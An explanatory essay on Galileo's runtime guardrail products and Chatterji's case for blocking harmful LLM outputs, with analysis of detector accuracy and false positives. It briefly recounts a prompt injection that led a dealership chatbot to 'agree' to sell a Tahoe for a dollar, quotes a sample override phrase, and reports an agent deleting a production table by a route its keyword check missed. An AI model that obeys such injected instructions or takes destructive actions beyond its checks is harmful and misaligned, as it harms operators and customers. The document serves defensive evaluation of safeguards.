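# Vikram Chatterji's case for runtime guardrails in enterprise language-model deployments

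## Chatterji, Galileo and what a runtime guardrail is

A runtime guardrail is software that checks the text entering or leaving a language model while an application is running, and can block or change that text before it reaches the model or the user. Companies use guardrails in customer-service chatbots and other products built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar tools. Vikram Chatterji, co-founder of the San Francisco startup Galileo and its chief executive at the time, argued for guardrails in spring 2024, when the company launched its own, Galileo Protect. He presented them as the next step beyond monitoring, which records a harmful message and alerts staff after the fact.

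### From training data to live traffic

Chatterji came to the subject as a product manager at Google AI. In an interview with Cerebral Valley, *Galileo's GenAI Studio is taking model evals to the next level*, he said his team worked with BERT, an early Google language model, and built applications for large companies in financial services, retail, healthcare and contact centers. *Meet Yash Sheth, whose Galileo aims to improve A.I. modeling* (Pompliano, 2023) reports that some of that work involved models that extracted specific information from the scanned identity documents banks collect from customers.

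Sources differ on how long Chatterji led product management at Google AI. The biography on Splunk's *Vikram Chatterji's Blog Posts* gives a decade. That looks too long, since an older profile, Product School's *Vikram Chatterji*, lists work on Android phones and payments at Google, and a year and a half at a startup named Premise. Stackforce's *Vikram Chatterji*, apparently a copy of his LinkedIn page, dates the Google AI job to 2018–2021 and the BERT applications to 2019–20.

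He started Galileo with Atindriyo Sanyal, who had worked on Apple's Siri and on machine-learning systems at Uber, and Yash Sheth, who had built speech-recognition models at Google. Chatterji dates the founding to February 2021; VentureBeat said it was late that year.

Chatterji told VentureBeat in November 2022 that the models themselves had been easy to get, and that 80 to 90% of the work was finding and cleaning up faulty data. Galileo's first product therefore searched training data for errors. The company came out of stealth with it in May 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Galileo exits stealth mode with $5.1M in funding* (2022).

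As customers took up LLMs, Galileo turned from the data to the models' output. AIwire's *Galileo Introduces LLM Studio* (2023) dates the general release of its LLM platform to September 2023. The modules then had the names Prompt, Fine-Tune and Monitor. By spring 2024 Galileo was selling three products:

- Evaluate, for testing an application before release;
- Observe, for monitoring it in use;
- Protect, for intercepting messages.

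Chatterji announced Protect on April 30, 2024, but an undated Galileo documentation page lists it as a private beta for select customers, so it may have had limited availability for a time. He is now a product leader at Cisco, which bought Galileo in 2026. He has lately written about AI budgets, and argues in *Stop Budgeting for Tokens. Start Budgeting for Outcomes* that companies should measure the cost of AI together with its quality.

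### One question, start to finish

Suppose a broadband company runs a support chatbot, and a new customer asks whether she can cancel her contract without a fee. A general-purpose model has no reliable knowledge of this company's terms. Most such chatbots get around that with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the application fetches relevant documents and hands them to the model along with the question. In outline:

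1. The application converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It has already done the same for every passage in the company's documents.
2. It picks the passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, a Galileo paper on detecting hallucinations, took the top four passages from a collection of 250,000.
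3. It assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the passages and the question, and sends this to the model.
4. The model writes a reply, and the application shows it to the customer.

A guardrail can check the customer's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the customer. *Introducing Protect* (Chatterji, 2024) describes the product as doing both. The software has more information when it checks the reply, because it can compare the reply with the question and the passages.

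AI agents carry out tasks by choosing and calling other software, so their actions are also worth checking. A 2026 Galileo product page gives the example of a telephone company's support chat in which a customer asks to move his father's number to another service. The chatbot agrees, and a guardrail flags the transfer as an action on someone else's account without consent.

### What goes wrong

Four problems recur in the case for guardrails. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources don't support. For example, the chatbot tells a customer she has 30 days to cancel for free when the broadband company's terms allow 14. Toxic output is abusive or offensive text, as when the chatbot insults a customer who complains about a bill. Leakage of personally identifiable information (PII) is the disclosure of details that identify a particular person, as when a customer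 asks about an outage on her street and the reply includes a neighbor's name and address.

Prompt injection is text written to make a model ignore its instructions or act against its operator's wishes. For example, a customer might tell a chatbot to disregard all earlier rules and confirm a full refund. Often the aim is to extract sensitive information, such as records from the model's training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Galileo debuts Protect hallucination firewall* (2024). An injection may result in a leak or an abusive reply. A company can filter out the malicious prompt or overwrite the reply it produced.

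A guardrail can catch a hallucination only in the model's output, because an honest question about cancellation fees gives no sign that the model will get the number wrong.

In his launch post, Chatterji named hallucinations, prompt attacks and data leaks as the biggest risks for companies. Toxicity was less prominent in the launch, appearing as "offensive inputs" and "unsafe responses" in the press release, AIwire's *Galileo Introduces Protect, a Real-Time Hallucination Firewall to Safeguard Enterprise Generative AI* (2024).

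### Unsupported versus untrue

The word "hallucination" covers two faults, and a detector for one can miss the other. A closed-domain hallucination is a statement that the documents given to the model do not support. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of an article summary that adds information not in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world.

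The two can differ. Suppose the only information in the passages retrieved for the broadband customer is that the free cancellation period is 14 days.

| The chatbot's reply | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? | Kind of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has 14 days | Yes | Yes | None |
| She has 30 days | No | No | Both |
| She has 14 days, and the company's head office is in Denver (it is) | Only the first half | Yes | Closed-domain |
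| She has 14 days (the company has since cut this to 7 and left the old page up) | Yes | No | Open-domain |

The last row is a slightly awkward fit because OpenAI's definition restricts open-domain hallucinations to false claims made without reference to any supplied text, which would exclude a faithful copy of an outdated page. Friel and Sanyal's wording, "false claims about the world made by the LLM", includes it. Under either definition, the customer gets the wrong number and a check against the documents does not detect the error.

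The closed-domain kind is attractive to a guardrail vendor because the software already has what it needs for the check and only has to compare the reply with the passages. Catching an open-domain error requires outside knowledge of the world, usually from another language model with gaps of its own. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper about the open-domain kind, finds no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur: if one can verify a reply against its source text, one can filter out the bad replies. An output guardrail on a RAG chatbot is such a filter, and it is limited by how accurately it can verify replies.

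OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-4 at launch scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

True statements can fail a check made only against the documents. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a page from a competing vendor, explains that an application that promises answers grounded in its sources cannot verify an extra claim, so detection treats "unsupported and false the same way". By this standard, the Denver sentence in the table would count as a fault.

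Galileo measured the two kinds separately. Galileo's *Context Adherence* describes the closed-domain measure, which scores a reply near 1 if the supplied text supports it and near 0 if not. The open-domain measure is Correctness, which Galileo defined as a test for factual errors unconnected to any particular document. It remains in the product under Cisco. Confusingly, Galileo's *Identifying Hallucinations* links Correctness, the open-domain measure, with "closed-book" questions, where the model has no documents to consult, and Adherence, the closed-domain measure, with "open-book" ones. One line of the *ChainPoll* paper also assigns Adherence to open-domain hallucination, but this is plainly a slip, because the next paragraph assigns it correctly.

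### The same wrong answer, caught at three different times

Testing before launch might have stopped the company from releasing the version of the chatbot that promised the customer 30 days. Its engineers would ask the chatbot sample questions, score the replies, and find that the answers about cancellation don't match the terms. They would then change the prompt, the model or the retrieval step and run the same questions again. Galileo's product for this testing was Evaluate.

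Testing has two limits. Friel and Sanyal point out that nobody can prepare a correct answer for every question that live users might send. A question that passed in testing can also fail later, because an LLM may answer it differently each time. Sheth stressed this difficulty in BigDATAwire's *Developing a Trust Layer for AI Systems* (2025).

With monitoring, the reply goes out to the customer. Observe scores it, logs the low score and alerts an employee, who can trace the cause and perhaps send the customer a correction. In the press release, an engineer at Clearwater Analytics, a Galileo customer, credited Observe with cutting the time to respond to LLM problems from days to minutes. Even if this testimonial from the vendor's own announcement is accurate, the broadband customer has had those minutes to read the reply and act on it.

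With interception, Protect scores the reply before the customer sees it and, if a rule applies, replaces it with something else, such as an apology that the chatbot cannot answer. SiliconANGLE reported that Observe alerts administrators when a reply breaks one of Protect's rules, and that Evaluate helps engineers find out why.

Galileo used the word "guardrail" more loosely than this. Chatterji's *Announcing LLM Studio*, the 2023 post that introduced the earlier modules, uses "Guardrail Metrics" to mean scores that engineers use in testing and monitoring. Galileo had no product that blocked anything at the time. Protect later drew on the same store of metrics to control what customers could read.

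### What a mistake costs

That change of use makes two properties of a detector, the model or rule that produces the score, matter much more.

One is latency, the delay a check adds before the user sees a reply. It hardly matters in monitoring, since the user already has the answer. An intercepting guardrail has to finish before the reply appears, and checking both the question and the reply may add the delay twice. "Nobody wants to talk to a chatbot that takes two seconds to respond," Sanyal said in the press release. Some detectors are too slow for intercepting guardrails, however accurate they are. Friel and Sanyal mention academic methods that can take hours to process a full dataset.

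The other is how often the detector flags harmless replies or misses bad ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies are bad, and the detector flags 25 replies, 15 of which are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are bad, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of bad replies that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The 10 harmless replies it flagged are false positives.

In monitoring, those 10 false positives mean that a reviewer opens and closes 10 records unnecessarily, but in interception, the guardrail blocks good answers to 10 customers who asked reasonable questions. Guardrails can also block reasonable inputs. For instance, a crude filter for prompt injection might stop a customer's message that says "ignore my last message, I meant the other account".

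Most detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which the guardrail acts. A company can raise the cutoff to block fewer good replies, but more bad ones will then get through. It can therefore make sense to run one detector with a low cutoff for alerts and a high one for blocking.

The problem gets worse as bad replies become rarer. Suppose the chatbot improves so that only 20 replies in 10,000 are bad, while the detector's error rates stay the same. It catches 15 of the 20 bad replies, but it also flags about 102 of the 9,980 good ones. Precision falls from 60% to about 13%, and the guardrail blocks nearly seven good replies for every bad one it catches.

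## Why Chatterji said companies must block bad outputs and not only monitor them

In his launch post of April 30, 2024, Chatterji argued that monitoring leaves a company reacting to failures that have already reached a customer. He called interception "the next step" toward secure and compliant systems, but did not write that companies must block bad outputs.

### The argument

In outline, Chatterji reasoned as follows:

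1. AI failures had already embarrassed companies in public, with consequences that ranged "from mild to dire". He named three: Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, and Google's stock slipped after its chatbot Bard made an error.
2. Many teams wanted more than monitoring. They weren't content to react to prompt attacks and hallucinations, and wanted to stop them.
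3. Most teams had no way to intercept anything. The rest had improvised with conditional statements and feature flags (switches in the code that turn a function on or off), and struggled to manage the result.
4. Above all, teams lacked detectors that were accurate, fast and cheap enough for the job.
5. Galileo had now built such detectors, so interception had become practical.

Chatterji's argument depends mostly on the shortage of good detectors, which explains why companies that wanted to block bad replies hadn't already done so. A conditional statement can catch a reply that contains a phone number, but it can't detect that a reply about cancellation fees contradicts the company's terms.

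In a mid-2024 interview with Cerebral Valley, Chatterji said that customers of Observe, Galileo's monitoring product, liked its measures of hallucination, security and privacy, and kept asking whether Galileo could stop harmful responses from reaching the user. To do that, Galileo's software had to run inside the application, whereas a monitoring tool can work from a copy of the traffic.

Requests like these are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of need, because people who already pay for monitoring are the most likely to buy a higher-tier product.

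### Air Canada, the one-dollar Tahoe and Bard

Interception could plausibly have prevented two of the three failures, Air Canada's and the car dealership's.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. As the law firm Lerners recounts, the chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out retroactive claims. Moffatt didn't open the page and later learned the policy from Air Canada employees, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline "did not take reasonable care" to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, as CTV News'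 *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports.

An output guardrail that compared the reply with the airline's own page could have caught the contradiction, though an input guardrail could not.

ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, though, and the tribunal called the chatbot an "automated system", according to Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The bad advice may well have come from a scripted answer rather than a language model. In that case, Air Canada could have fixed it by correcting the script.

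Chatterji listed the Tahoe offer among public examples of hallucination, but The Decoder treats it as prompt injection. That label fits better because the chatbot followed a customer's instructions rather than making up a fact about the car. A user named Chris Bakke told the ChatGPT-based chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, to agree with anything the customer said. He also told it to end each response with a statement that it was a legally binding offer, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot then accepted his offer of one dollar for a Tahoe. An input detector for injection could easily have flagged Bakke's message, and an output rule against binding offers would also have worked.

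The dealership's case also shows the limits of monitoring. Another visitor got the chatbot to write computer code, and strangers joined in after his screenshots spread, according to Futurism. Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, had already received an alert about unusually high traffic when an employee told him about the pranks, Market Realist reports. But the alert could not take back replies that people were sharing online. Futurism reports that the offer did not stand, so the dealership suffered only some embarrassment and the loss of the chatbot, which Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* says it promptly dropped.

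In February 2023, Google published an advertisement with a Bard answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with a different telescope in 2004. To catch this open-domain error, a detector would have needed more information about the history of astronomy than Bard had. Google's staff could also have checked the claim before publishing it, since no customer was waiting for a reply.

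### "Dozens" of teams and one named customer

The rest of Chatterji's evidence came from Galileo's own contacts. He wrote that the company had interviewed "dozens of AI teams" about how they safeguarded inputs and outputs. He didn't give an exact number, describe how Galileo chose the teams, or say how many had live applications.

If most of the teams Galileo interviewed were already serving customers without interception, companies were evidently adopting LLMs without it, but if most were stuck in pilots, the lack of interception might have been the reason, or one of several. Galileo also held the interviews when it was setting out to build an interception product, so it presumably had an answer in mind.

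Chatterji later described the market differently. In December 2025 he appeared on Chain of Thought, a podcast that Galileo sponsored and whose host, Conor Bronsdon, had recently left the company. For maybe the first two years, he said, people "did not care about scalable evals" or accurate ones. (An eval is a test that scores a model's output.) They wanted traces, the step-by-step records of what an application did, and were happy with those. He didn't say when the two years began, but if he was counting from the launch of Galileo's LLM platform in 2023, they include the spring when many teams supposedly wanted more than monitoring.

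The launch post names only one customer, Clearwater Analytics, which makes investment software. Chatterji credited Galileo with a 30% boost in efficiency there but did not explain what had become more efficient. He also cited a faster response to problems, but Clearwater engineer Darrel Cherry attributed that gain to Observe and said that Protect "will take this a step further". In the press release two days later, as AIwire carried it, the quotation reads "takes this a step further", but the release gives no new result to explain the change of tense.

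Clearwater's experience is therefore evidence for monitoring. Cherry did expect guardrails to help the company bring AI products to customers faster, which is the closest the launch post comes to evidence about adoption.

Galileo's revenue is no better a guide. Chatterji, Sheth and Sanyal reported in *Announcing our Series B, Evaluation Intelligence Platform*, a post about the company's $45 million funding round in October 2024, that revenue had grown 834% since the start of the year and that the number of enterprise customers had quadrupled. These figures cover the whole company. Chatterji had also told Cerebral Valley in mid-2024 that recurring revenue had been tripling every quarter since the LLM platform's launch. If so, growth in the first two quarters of 2024 would account for nearly all of the 834%, and Protect was on sale for only about two months of that period.

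### Adoption

The launch post is about safer and more efficient systems, and Chatterji didn't claim in it that adoption depended on intercepting bad outputs. He came closer in June 2024, when Galileo released Luna, its family of small detection models. In DBTA's *Galileo Luna Helps Enterprises Bring Trustworthy AI to Production*, he said that for generative AI to reach mass adoption, it was "crucial" that companies could check hundreds of thousands of responses in real time for problems such as hallucinations, toxicity and security risks.

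Chatterji called evaluation crucial, but a company could meet that condition by monitoring every response and blocking none. Because blocking requires real-time evaluation, his statement is compatible with a case for guardrails, though it is not an argument for them.

The October funding post is also about measurement. In it, Chatterji and colleagues wrote that AI developers had ended up with many applications in a "long-running POC graveyard". A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial version that a company builds to see whether an idea works. The phrase describes what the founders had seen before they started Galileo in 2021, when the best way to check a language model's output was to have people read it, which was slow, expensive and error-prone. They blamed the graveyard on poor measurement. In SiliconANGLE's *AI observability firm Galileo raises $45M to improve AI model accuracy* (2024),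 Chatterji said that teams still relied on human reviewers or on LLMs as judges, so he evidently thought the problem had persisted.

Chatterji's most detailed story of a rescued pilot from 2024 doesn't involve blocking. He told Cerebral Valley that a Fortune 50 consumer-goods company had spent months on a RAG application that wrote product descriptions, but many of the descriptions were still wildly inaccurate. Galileo's platform let the team see which parts of the system were at fault. Within a few days, a single engineer replaced the retriever and the embedding model, and the tool went live. If the account is right, the company needed a better diagnosis, since a guardrail on the old version would have blocked many of its product descriptions.

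### Agents

The argument for blocking got stronger as Galileo's customers moved from chatbots to agents. In early 2025 Chatterji told VentureBeat that some customers had begun adopting agents over the previous six to eight months, and that going from generating text to completing a task had been "a very big chasm". A company can correct a wrong reply with a follow-up message if the recipient hasn't yet acted on it, but it may be unable to reverse a payment or restore a deleted file, so an alert that arrives after an agent has acted helps much less.

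When Galileo launched a platform for agents in July 2025, it said guardrails have to trigger before an agent's tools run because a single bad action can expose sensitive data or cost real money, according to APMdigest's *Galileo Announces Free Agent Reliability Platform*. Chatterji described the process on Chain of Thought that month. A developer learns that one tool keeps failing in a particular way and writes a detector for that failure. In live use, the software blocks the tool's action, or takes a different one, before the agent finishes the task.

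Chatterji called the change a "shift from reactive debugging to proactive intelligence", though at the launch he used the phrase for a feature that diagnoses failures for developers. By December he was applying the same contrast to the control of live agents. He said monitoring platforms had to become proactive because agents need rerouting while they run, as they choose tools and hand work to one another. He added that Galileo had been "shouting from the rooftops" about this since it launched Protect. After the company was sold, Lin made the same point in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, a 2026 post from the Cisco subsidiary that was integrating the technology, writing that Galileo "doesn't just detect undesirable behavior; it blocks it."

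In *Announcing Agent Control*, a March 2026 post about an open-source tool for managing guardrails, Sheth described how an agent at an unnamed Fortune 500 company had deleted a table from a live database the month before. The team's guardrail was a conditional statement that searched the agent's database commands for the words "DROP TABLE". The agent deleted the table through a different tool, which the statement didn't cover, and engineers had to shut the agent down in the middle of the night.

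The story is anonymous and comes from a company that offers a remedy. Still, the improvised check is the kind Chatterji had described two years earlier, and monitoring could have reported the failure but not blocked it.

### Which companies, and which checks

Chatterji thought the risk varied from company to company, and he explained why in *Can Your AI Strategy Be Future Proof?*, an episode of the software podcast Dev Interrupted, probably from early 2025.

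Chatterji contrasted banks with delivery companies such as DoorDash and Instacart. He said a public mistake could ruin a bank's reputation and put it out of business. At a delivery company, a chatbot's mistake is "not going to be the end of the world", because the company isn't handling people's money. He saw banks moving carefully while the younger technology companies experimented and learned from their failures.

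Not every company may need to block bad outputs. For a delivery company, an occasional wrong answer may do less harm than a guardrail that blocks good answers.

He also recommended releasing an application to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%, and learning at each stage, which limits the damage even if no individual reply is caught. Suppose the broadband company's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gives a bad reply in 2% of them. At full release, 200 customers a day get a bad reply. At 1%, two do, and monitoring gives the engineers a chance to fix the cause before more customers are exposed. Chatterji wanted guardrails in place during the rollout as well.

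In the December 2025 episode of Chain of Thought, Chatterji agreed with Bronsdon's suggestion that not every evaluation should become a runtime guardrail. He said a company should rank its evaluations by priority and turn only the top ones, perhaps a quarter of them, into guardrails. His example of a top priority was a bank's check that its agent follows the bank's own policies. The quarter was an offhand figure, but the principle is sensible because every extra guardrail produces its own false positives.

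In the same conversation he called evaluations for correctness and toxicity "pretty frivolous", and said they were not even the tip of the iceberg. His June 2024 list of things companies had to evaluate for mass adoption included toxicity, and a correctness check might have caught Bard's error. He complained that teams stop at these generic checks and never look for failures specific to their own business.

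### Whether companies were waiting for guardrails

Chatterji made his firmest statement about adoption on Chain of Thought in July 2025, when he said that companies were going all in on agents and "can't do that unless they have reliability protocols in place". Taken literally, this is false. Earlier that year, he himself told VentureBeat that a lot of companies were launching agents without good testing, with bad results. Sheth's Fortune 500 company had an agent working on a live database, protected only by a single conditional statement.

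A more modest version of the claim holds up better. Companies can launch without good guardrails, but some then pull back, as the Chevrolet dealership did. Philipp Krenn of Elastic, a search-software company and Galileo partner, described a wider pattern in the same July episode. He said many companies had put chatbots on their websites, and some withdrew them when users could talk them into saying the wrong thing. Much of the use had since moved inside companies, where employees have little reason to trick the software, so by his account the need for blocking depends heavily on who the users are. Krenn expected chatbots to return to customer-facing roles once they had the right guardrails.

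Executives at other companies in the business also named trust as the obstacle. João Moura, chief executive of the agent-software company CrewAI, said in Sheth's post that he had talked to hundreds of enterprise teams, and that they mostly worried about how to know an agent "won't do the wrong thing". Executives at Rubrik and ServiceNow made similar statements there, and all three companies were launch partners for the tool that the post announces. In *The Eval Engineering Lifecycle and How to Implement It*, a post on Splunk's blog, Bhavsar also calls trust the primary bottleneck, and says most AI projects fail because teams can't prove that their systems work reliably at scale. Evaluation provides that proof. Bhavsar discusses blocking separately, as the feature that distinguishes a production-grade system from a debugging tool.

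These people are informed, but they have something to sell, and none of them cites a survey of companies that held back. The analysts' figures quoted alongside such statements are forecasts of how widely AI will be used. SiliconANGLE, for example, cites a Gartner prediction that more than 80% of enterprises would be using generative AI by 2026, but that doesn't show whether they required guardrails before adopting it.

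The most concrete case Chatterji has offered is an unnamed large telecommunications company. He said in December 2025 that it had gone from one agent to 47 in eight months, with evaluations running on all of its traffic, because Galileo's methods had given it the "trust and control" to expand. The case concerns adoption directly, but he credited evaluation as a whole and didn't say how many of the 47 agents had guardrails that could block anything. He also said that platforms for building agents had proliferated in 2025, so the company might have added many of its agents without Galileo.

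## How Galileo Protect detects and blocks, and how accurate its detector was

Protect applies a company's rules to the scores that detectors give a message, so its blocking is only as accurate as those scores. Its hallucination detector, Luna, was fast and cheap, as Chatterji claimed, but at its published settings it would probably have blocked several good answers for every bad one.

### One reply through Protect

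Suppose a customer of the broadband company asks when the engineer is coming. The chatbot replies that he will be at 12 Elm Street, the address on her account, at nine on Tuesday. Before showing her this, the application sends the reply to Protect. The steps below follow Galileo's *Defining Rulesets, Rules, and Actions*, a documentation page from the time of the launch:

1. A detector scores the reply. The PII detector lists the kinds of personal information it finds, here an address. The toxicity detector gives a number.
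2. A rule compares the result with a target. In the example from Chatterji's launch post, a reply breaks the rule if the PII result contains "address".
3. A ruleset joins one or more rules to an action. It triggers only if the reply breaks all of its rules.
4. A stage is a list of rulesets in order of priority. If several trigger, Protect uses only the action of the one highest on the list.
5. Protect returns that action to the application, which carries it out.

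In Chatterji's example, the action is an override, which replaces the whole reply. The customer only wanted to know when to be at home, but she sees the message "Personal address detected in the model output. Sorry, I cannot answer that question." The rule doesn't check whose address it is, so it blocks her own address as well as other people's.

The launch post also listed redaction, which removes the offending words and keeps the rest. Redaction would have suited this customer better, since she would still have learned the time of the visit. But the documentation lists only two types of action, override and passthrough, and passthrough leaves the text unchanged. Chatterji's other option was a webhook, an automatic message to another program, which might then cancel a malicious user's account. In the documentation, a webhook accompanies an override or a passthrough, and by default Protect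 sends it when the ruleset triggers.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. One ruleset in the documentation triggers only when a reply both contains a Social Security number and scores above 0.8 for toxicity, so a polite reply with a Social Security number would pass. A company needs two rulesets to block replies with either fault.

Galileo recommended one stage for users' messages and another for the application's output. A company could write a stage into the application's code or store it centrally, where staff could change the rules without touching the code. This was an improvement on the scattered conditional statements Chatterji had complained about. However, the application still has to do the blocking. Galileo explains that a triggered ruleset only sends the application an instruction, so nothing is blocked if the developer ignores the result.

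### How Luna scores a reply

Galileo built Luna to decide whether a company's documents support a reply. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Luna* as an encoder, a model that reads and scores text but doesn't write any. It has 440 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it is much smaller than an LLM. Galileo started from a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another.

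Luna reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates the probability that the retrieved documents support each token in the reply. The documents are often too long to process at once, so Luna splits them across windows of 512 tokens, each of which also contains the question and the whole reply. If the question has 25 tokens and the reply has 75, each window has room for 412 tokens of documents, so 3,800 tokens of documents need ten windows.

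Luna then combines the scores:

- The support for a token is the highest probability it gets in any window.
- The support for the reply is the lowest support of any token in it.
- The hallucination probability is 1 minus the support for the reply.

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that she has 14 days to cancel and can do it online. One window contains the page about the cancellation period, and another contains the page about how to cancel. For three of the tokens, with invented scores:

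| Token | Window 1 | Window 2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| "days" | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| "online" | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the other tokens score at least as well, the support for the reply is 0.93 and the hallucination probability is 0.07. If the chatbot had written "30" instead, that token might have scored 0.06 in the first window and 0.04 in the second. Its support would be 0.06, and the reply's hallucination probability would be 0.94. A rule that blocks replies with a hallucination probability above 0.5 would allow the first reply and block the second.

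Scoring tokens matters because neither window supports the whole reply. A detector that gave each window a single score would mark the reply as unsupported by the first window because of "online" and by the second because of "14", and might flag a good answer. Belyi and colleagues tested this on full-length legal contracts. On inputs above 16,000 tokens, Luna's performance fell by 32% compared with short inputs, while that of a version without token scores fell by 44%.

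Taking the minimum makes Luna strict, since one doubtful token can give a long reply a low score. Even a phrase like "Glad to help!" has no support in a company's terms, so Belyi and colleagues had such phrases labeled as generally supported in the training data. Taking the maximum can let the wrong page support a claim. If one page gives home customers 14 days and another gives business customers 30, a reply that tells a home customer 30 days may count as supported because of the second page.

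Luna detects only closed-domain hallucinations. Belyi and colleagues say it is too small to have the world knowledge needed to detect open-domain ones. It would not flag a "14" copied from an outdated page.

### Chatterji's claims against the paper

In June 2024, Chatterji told VentureBeat that evaluations with Luna were "97% cheaper and 11x faster" than with GPT-3.5, and that Luna was more accurate.

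The first two figures match the paper. Belyi and colleagues estimated that checking ten queries a second would cost $1,750 a month with Luna and $59,616 with GPT-3.5. The launch post advertised "No Cost", by which Chatterji meant no expensive calls to another company's model. A customer still has to pay for the hardware, but at that volume the hardware costs less than a hundredth of a cent per query.

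On an input of 4,000 tokens, Luna took 0.23 seconds and GPT-3.5 took 2.5. Sanyal's remark about two-second chatbots, in the press release that AIwire carried, gives a rough limit of two seconds for the whole reply. GPT-3.5 would exceed that limit on the check alone, while Luna would leave about 1.8 seconds for finding the documents and writing the answer. At 16,000 tokens, Luna took 0.92 seconds, nearly half the limit.

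These timings exclude another delay. Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but Luna's verdict depends on the weakest token, so the application has to hold back the reply until it is complete.

The claim needs the most qualification on accuracy. The best test is *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the models source text and had them answer everyday questions, summarize news and describe businesses from structured data. Two people independently marked the unsupported passages in each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained any, so even the human labels have some noise.

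The table gives the results in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. RAGAS and TruLens are evaluation frameworks that, in this test, used GPT-3.5 for the checking.

| Detector | Precision, questions | Recall, questions | Precision, all tasks | Recall, all tasks | F1, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 61.6 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
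| Luna | 37.8 | 80.0 | 52.7 | 86.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 |
| TruLens | 22.8 | 92.5 | 46.5 | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 18.8 | 84.4 | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 |
| RAGAS | 31.2 | 41.9 | 62.0 | 44.8 | 52.0 |

Luna, a small model, beat GPT-3.5 overall and narrowly beat GPT-4-turbo, though GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on the business descriptions. Llama 2 did much better than Luna or GPT-4-turbo, but it is about 30 times Luna's size, and Niu and colleagues had trained it on other examples from RAGTruth. Luna had been trained only on question answering, with different data.

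Belyi and colleagues chose the cutoffs for Luna, RAGAS and TruLens that gave the best overall F1, apparently on the test data. That gives all three a small advantage over the prompted models.

Galileo also tested Luna on its own data from customer support, finance, law and other fields. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Luna scored 0.80, GPT-3.5 0.66, RAGAS 0.61 and TruLens 0.56.

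These results are weaker evidence because GPT-4-turbo labeled the answers in both the training and test data, so Luna's score measures how well it agrees with GPT-4-turbo. When GPT-4-turbo flagged answers to questions in RAGTruth, about two-thirds of those answers were fine. That test used a simple prompt, and Galileo's labeling was more careful. Galileo asked for reasoning and a verdict on each sentence, and repeated the job when the verdicts conflicted. But the paper doesn't report checking the labels on this data against human ones.

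VentureBeat reported that Luna could reach "95% or higher" accuracy for critical tasks once a customer had fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning helped. A version of Luna that had seen no financial data scored 0.64 on finance, and the full version scored 0.82. But 95% accuracy may mean very little, because only 5% of the financial answers in Galileo's data were hallucinated, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

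### Ten thousand answers

Estimating how Luna would have performed as a blocker requires its false-positive rate, the share of good answers it flags. The Luna paper doesn't report that rate, but RAGTruth's question-answering results allow an estimate.

The test set has 150 questions with six answers each, or 900 answers. Niu and colleagues don't say how many of these are hallucinated. Their figure of 29.1% is for all the question-answering data, most of which they used for training. But nearly all the published recall figures fit a total of 160 hallucinated answers in the test set. GPT-3.5's 84.4%, for example, is 135 out of 160, and Luna's 80.0% is 128 out of 160. That puts the hallucination rate at about 17.8%.

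If Luna caught 128 bad answers with a precision of 37.8%, it flagged about 339 answers in all, and 211 of those were good. There were 740 good answers, so its false-positive rate was about 28.5%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 80% of all answers, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

Now suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them hallucinated, and Luna's error rates stay the same:

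| | Blocked | Shown to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hallucinated answers | 400 | 100 |
| 9,500 good answers | about 2,710 | about 6,790 |

The guardrail would block almost a third of all answers, and only about 13% of the blocked ones would be bad. Few companies would accept that in a customer-service chatbot. The share of blocked answers that are bad would rise to about 44% if the chatbot hallucinated more often, at the 22% rate in Galileo's customer-support data.

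These figures are rough estimates, also because results on RAGTruth may understate or overstate the detector's accuracy on a particular company's documents, and because RAGTruth's labels count true but unsupported statements as hallucinations.

A company could choose a stricter cutoff than the one that gave the best F1. If Luna still caught 400 bad answers, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 28.5% to 4.2% for half of the blocked answers to be bad. Belyi and colleagues report the RAGTruth results at only one cutoff, so their results don't show how many more hallucinations a stricter one would let through.

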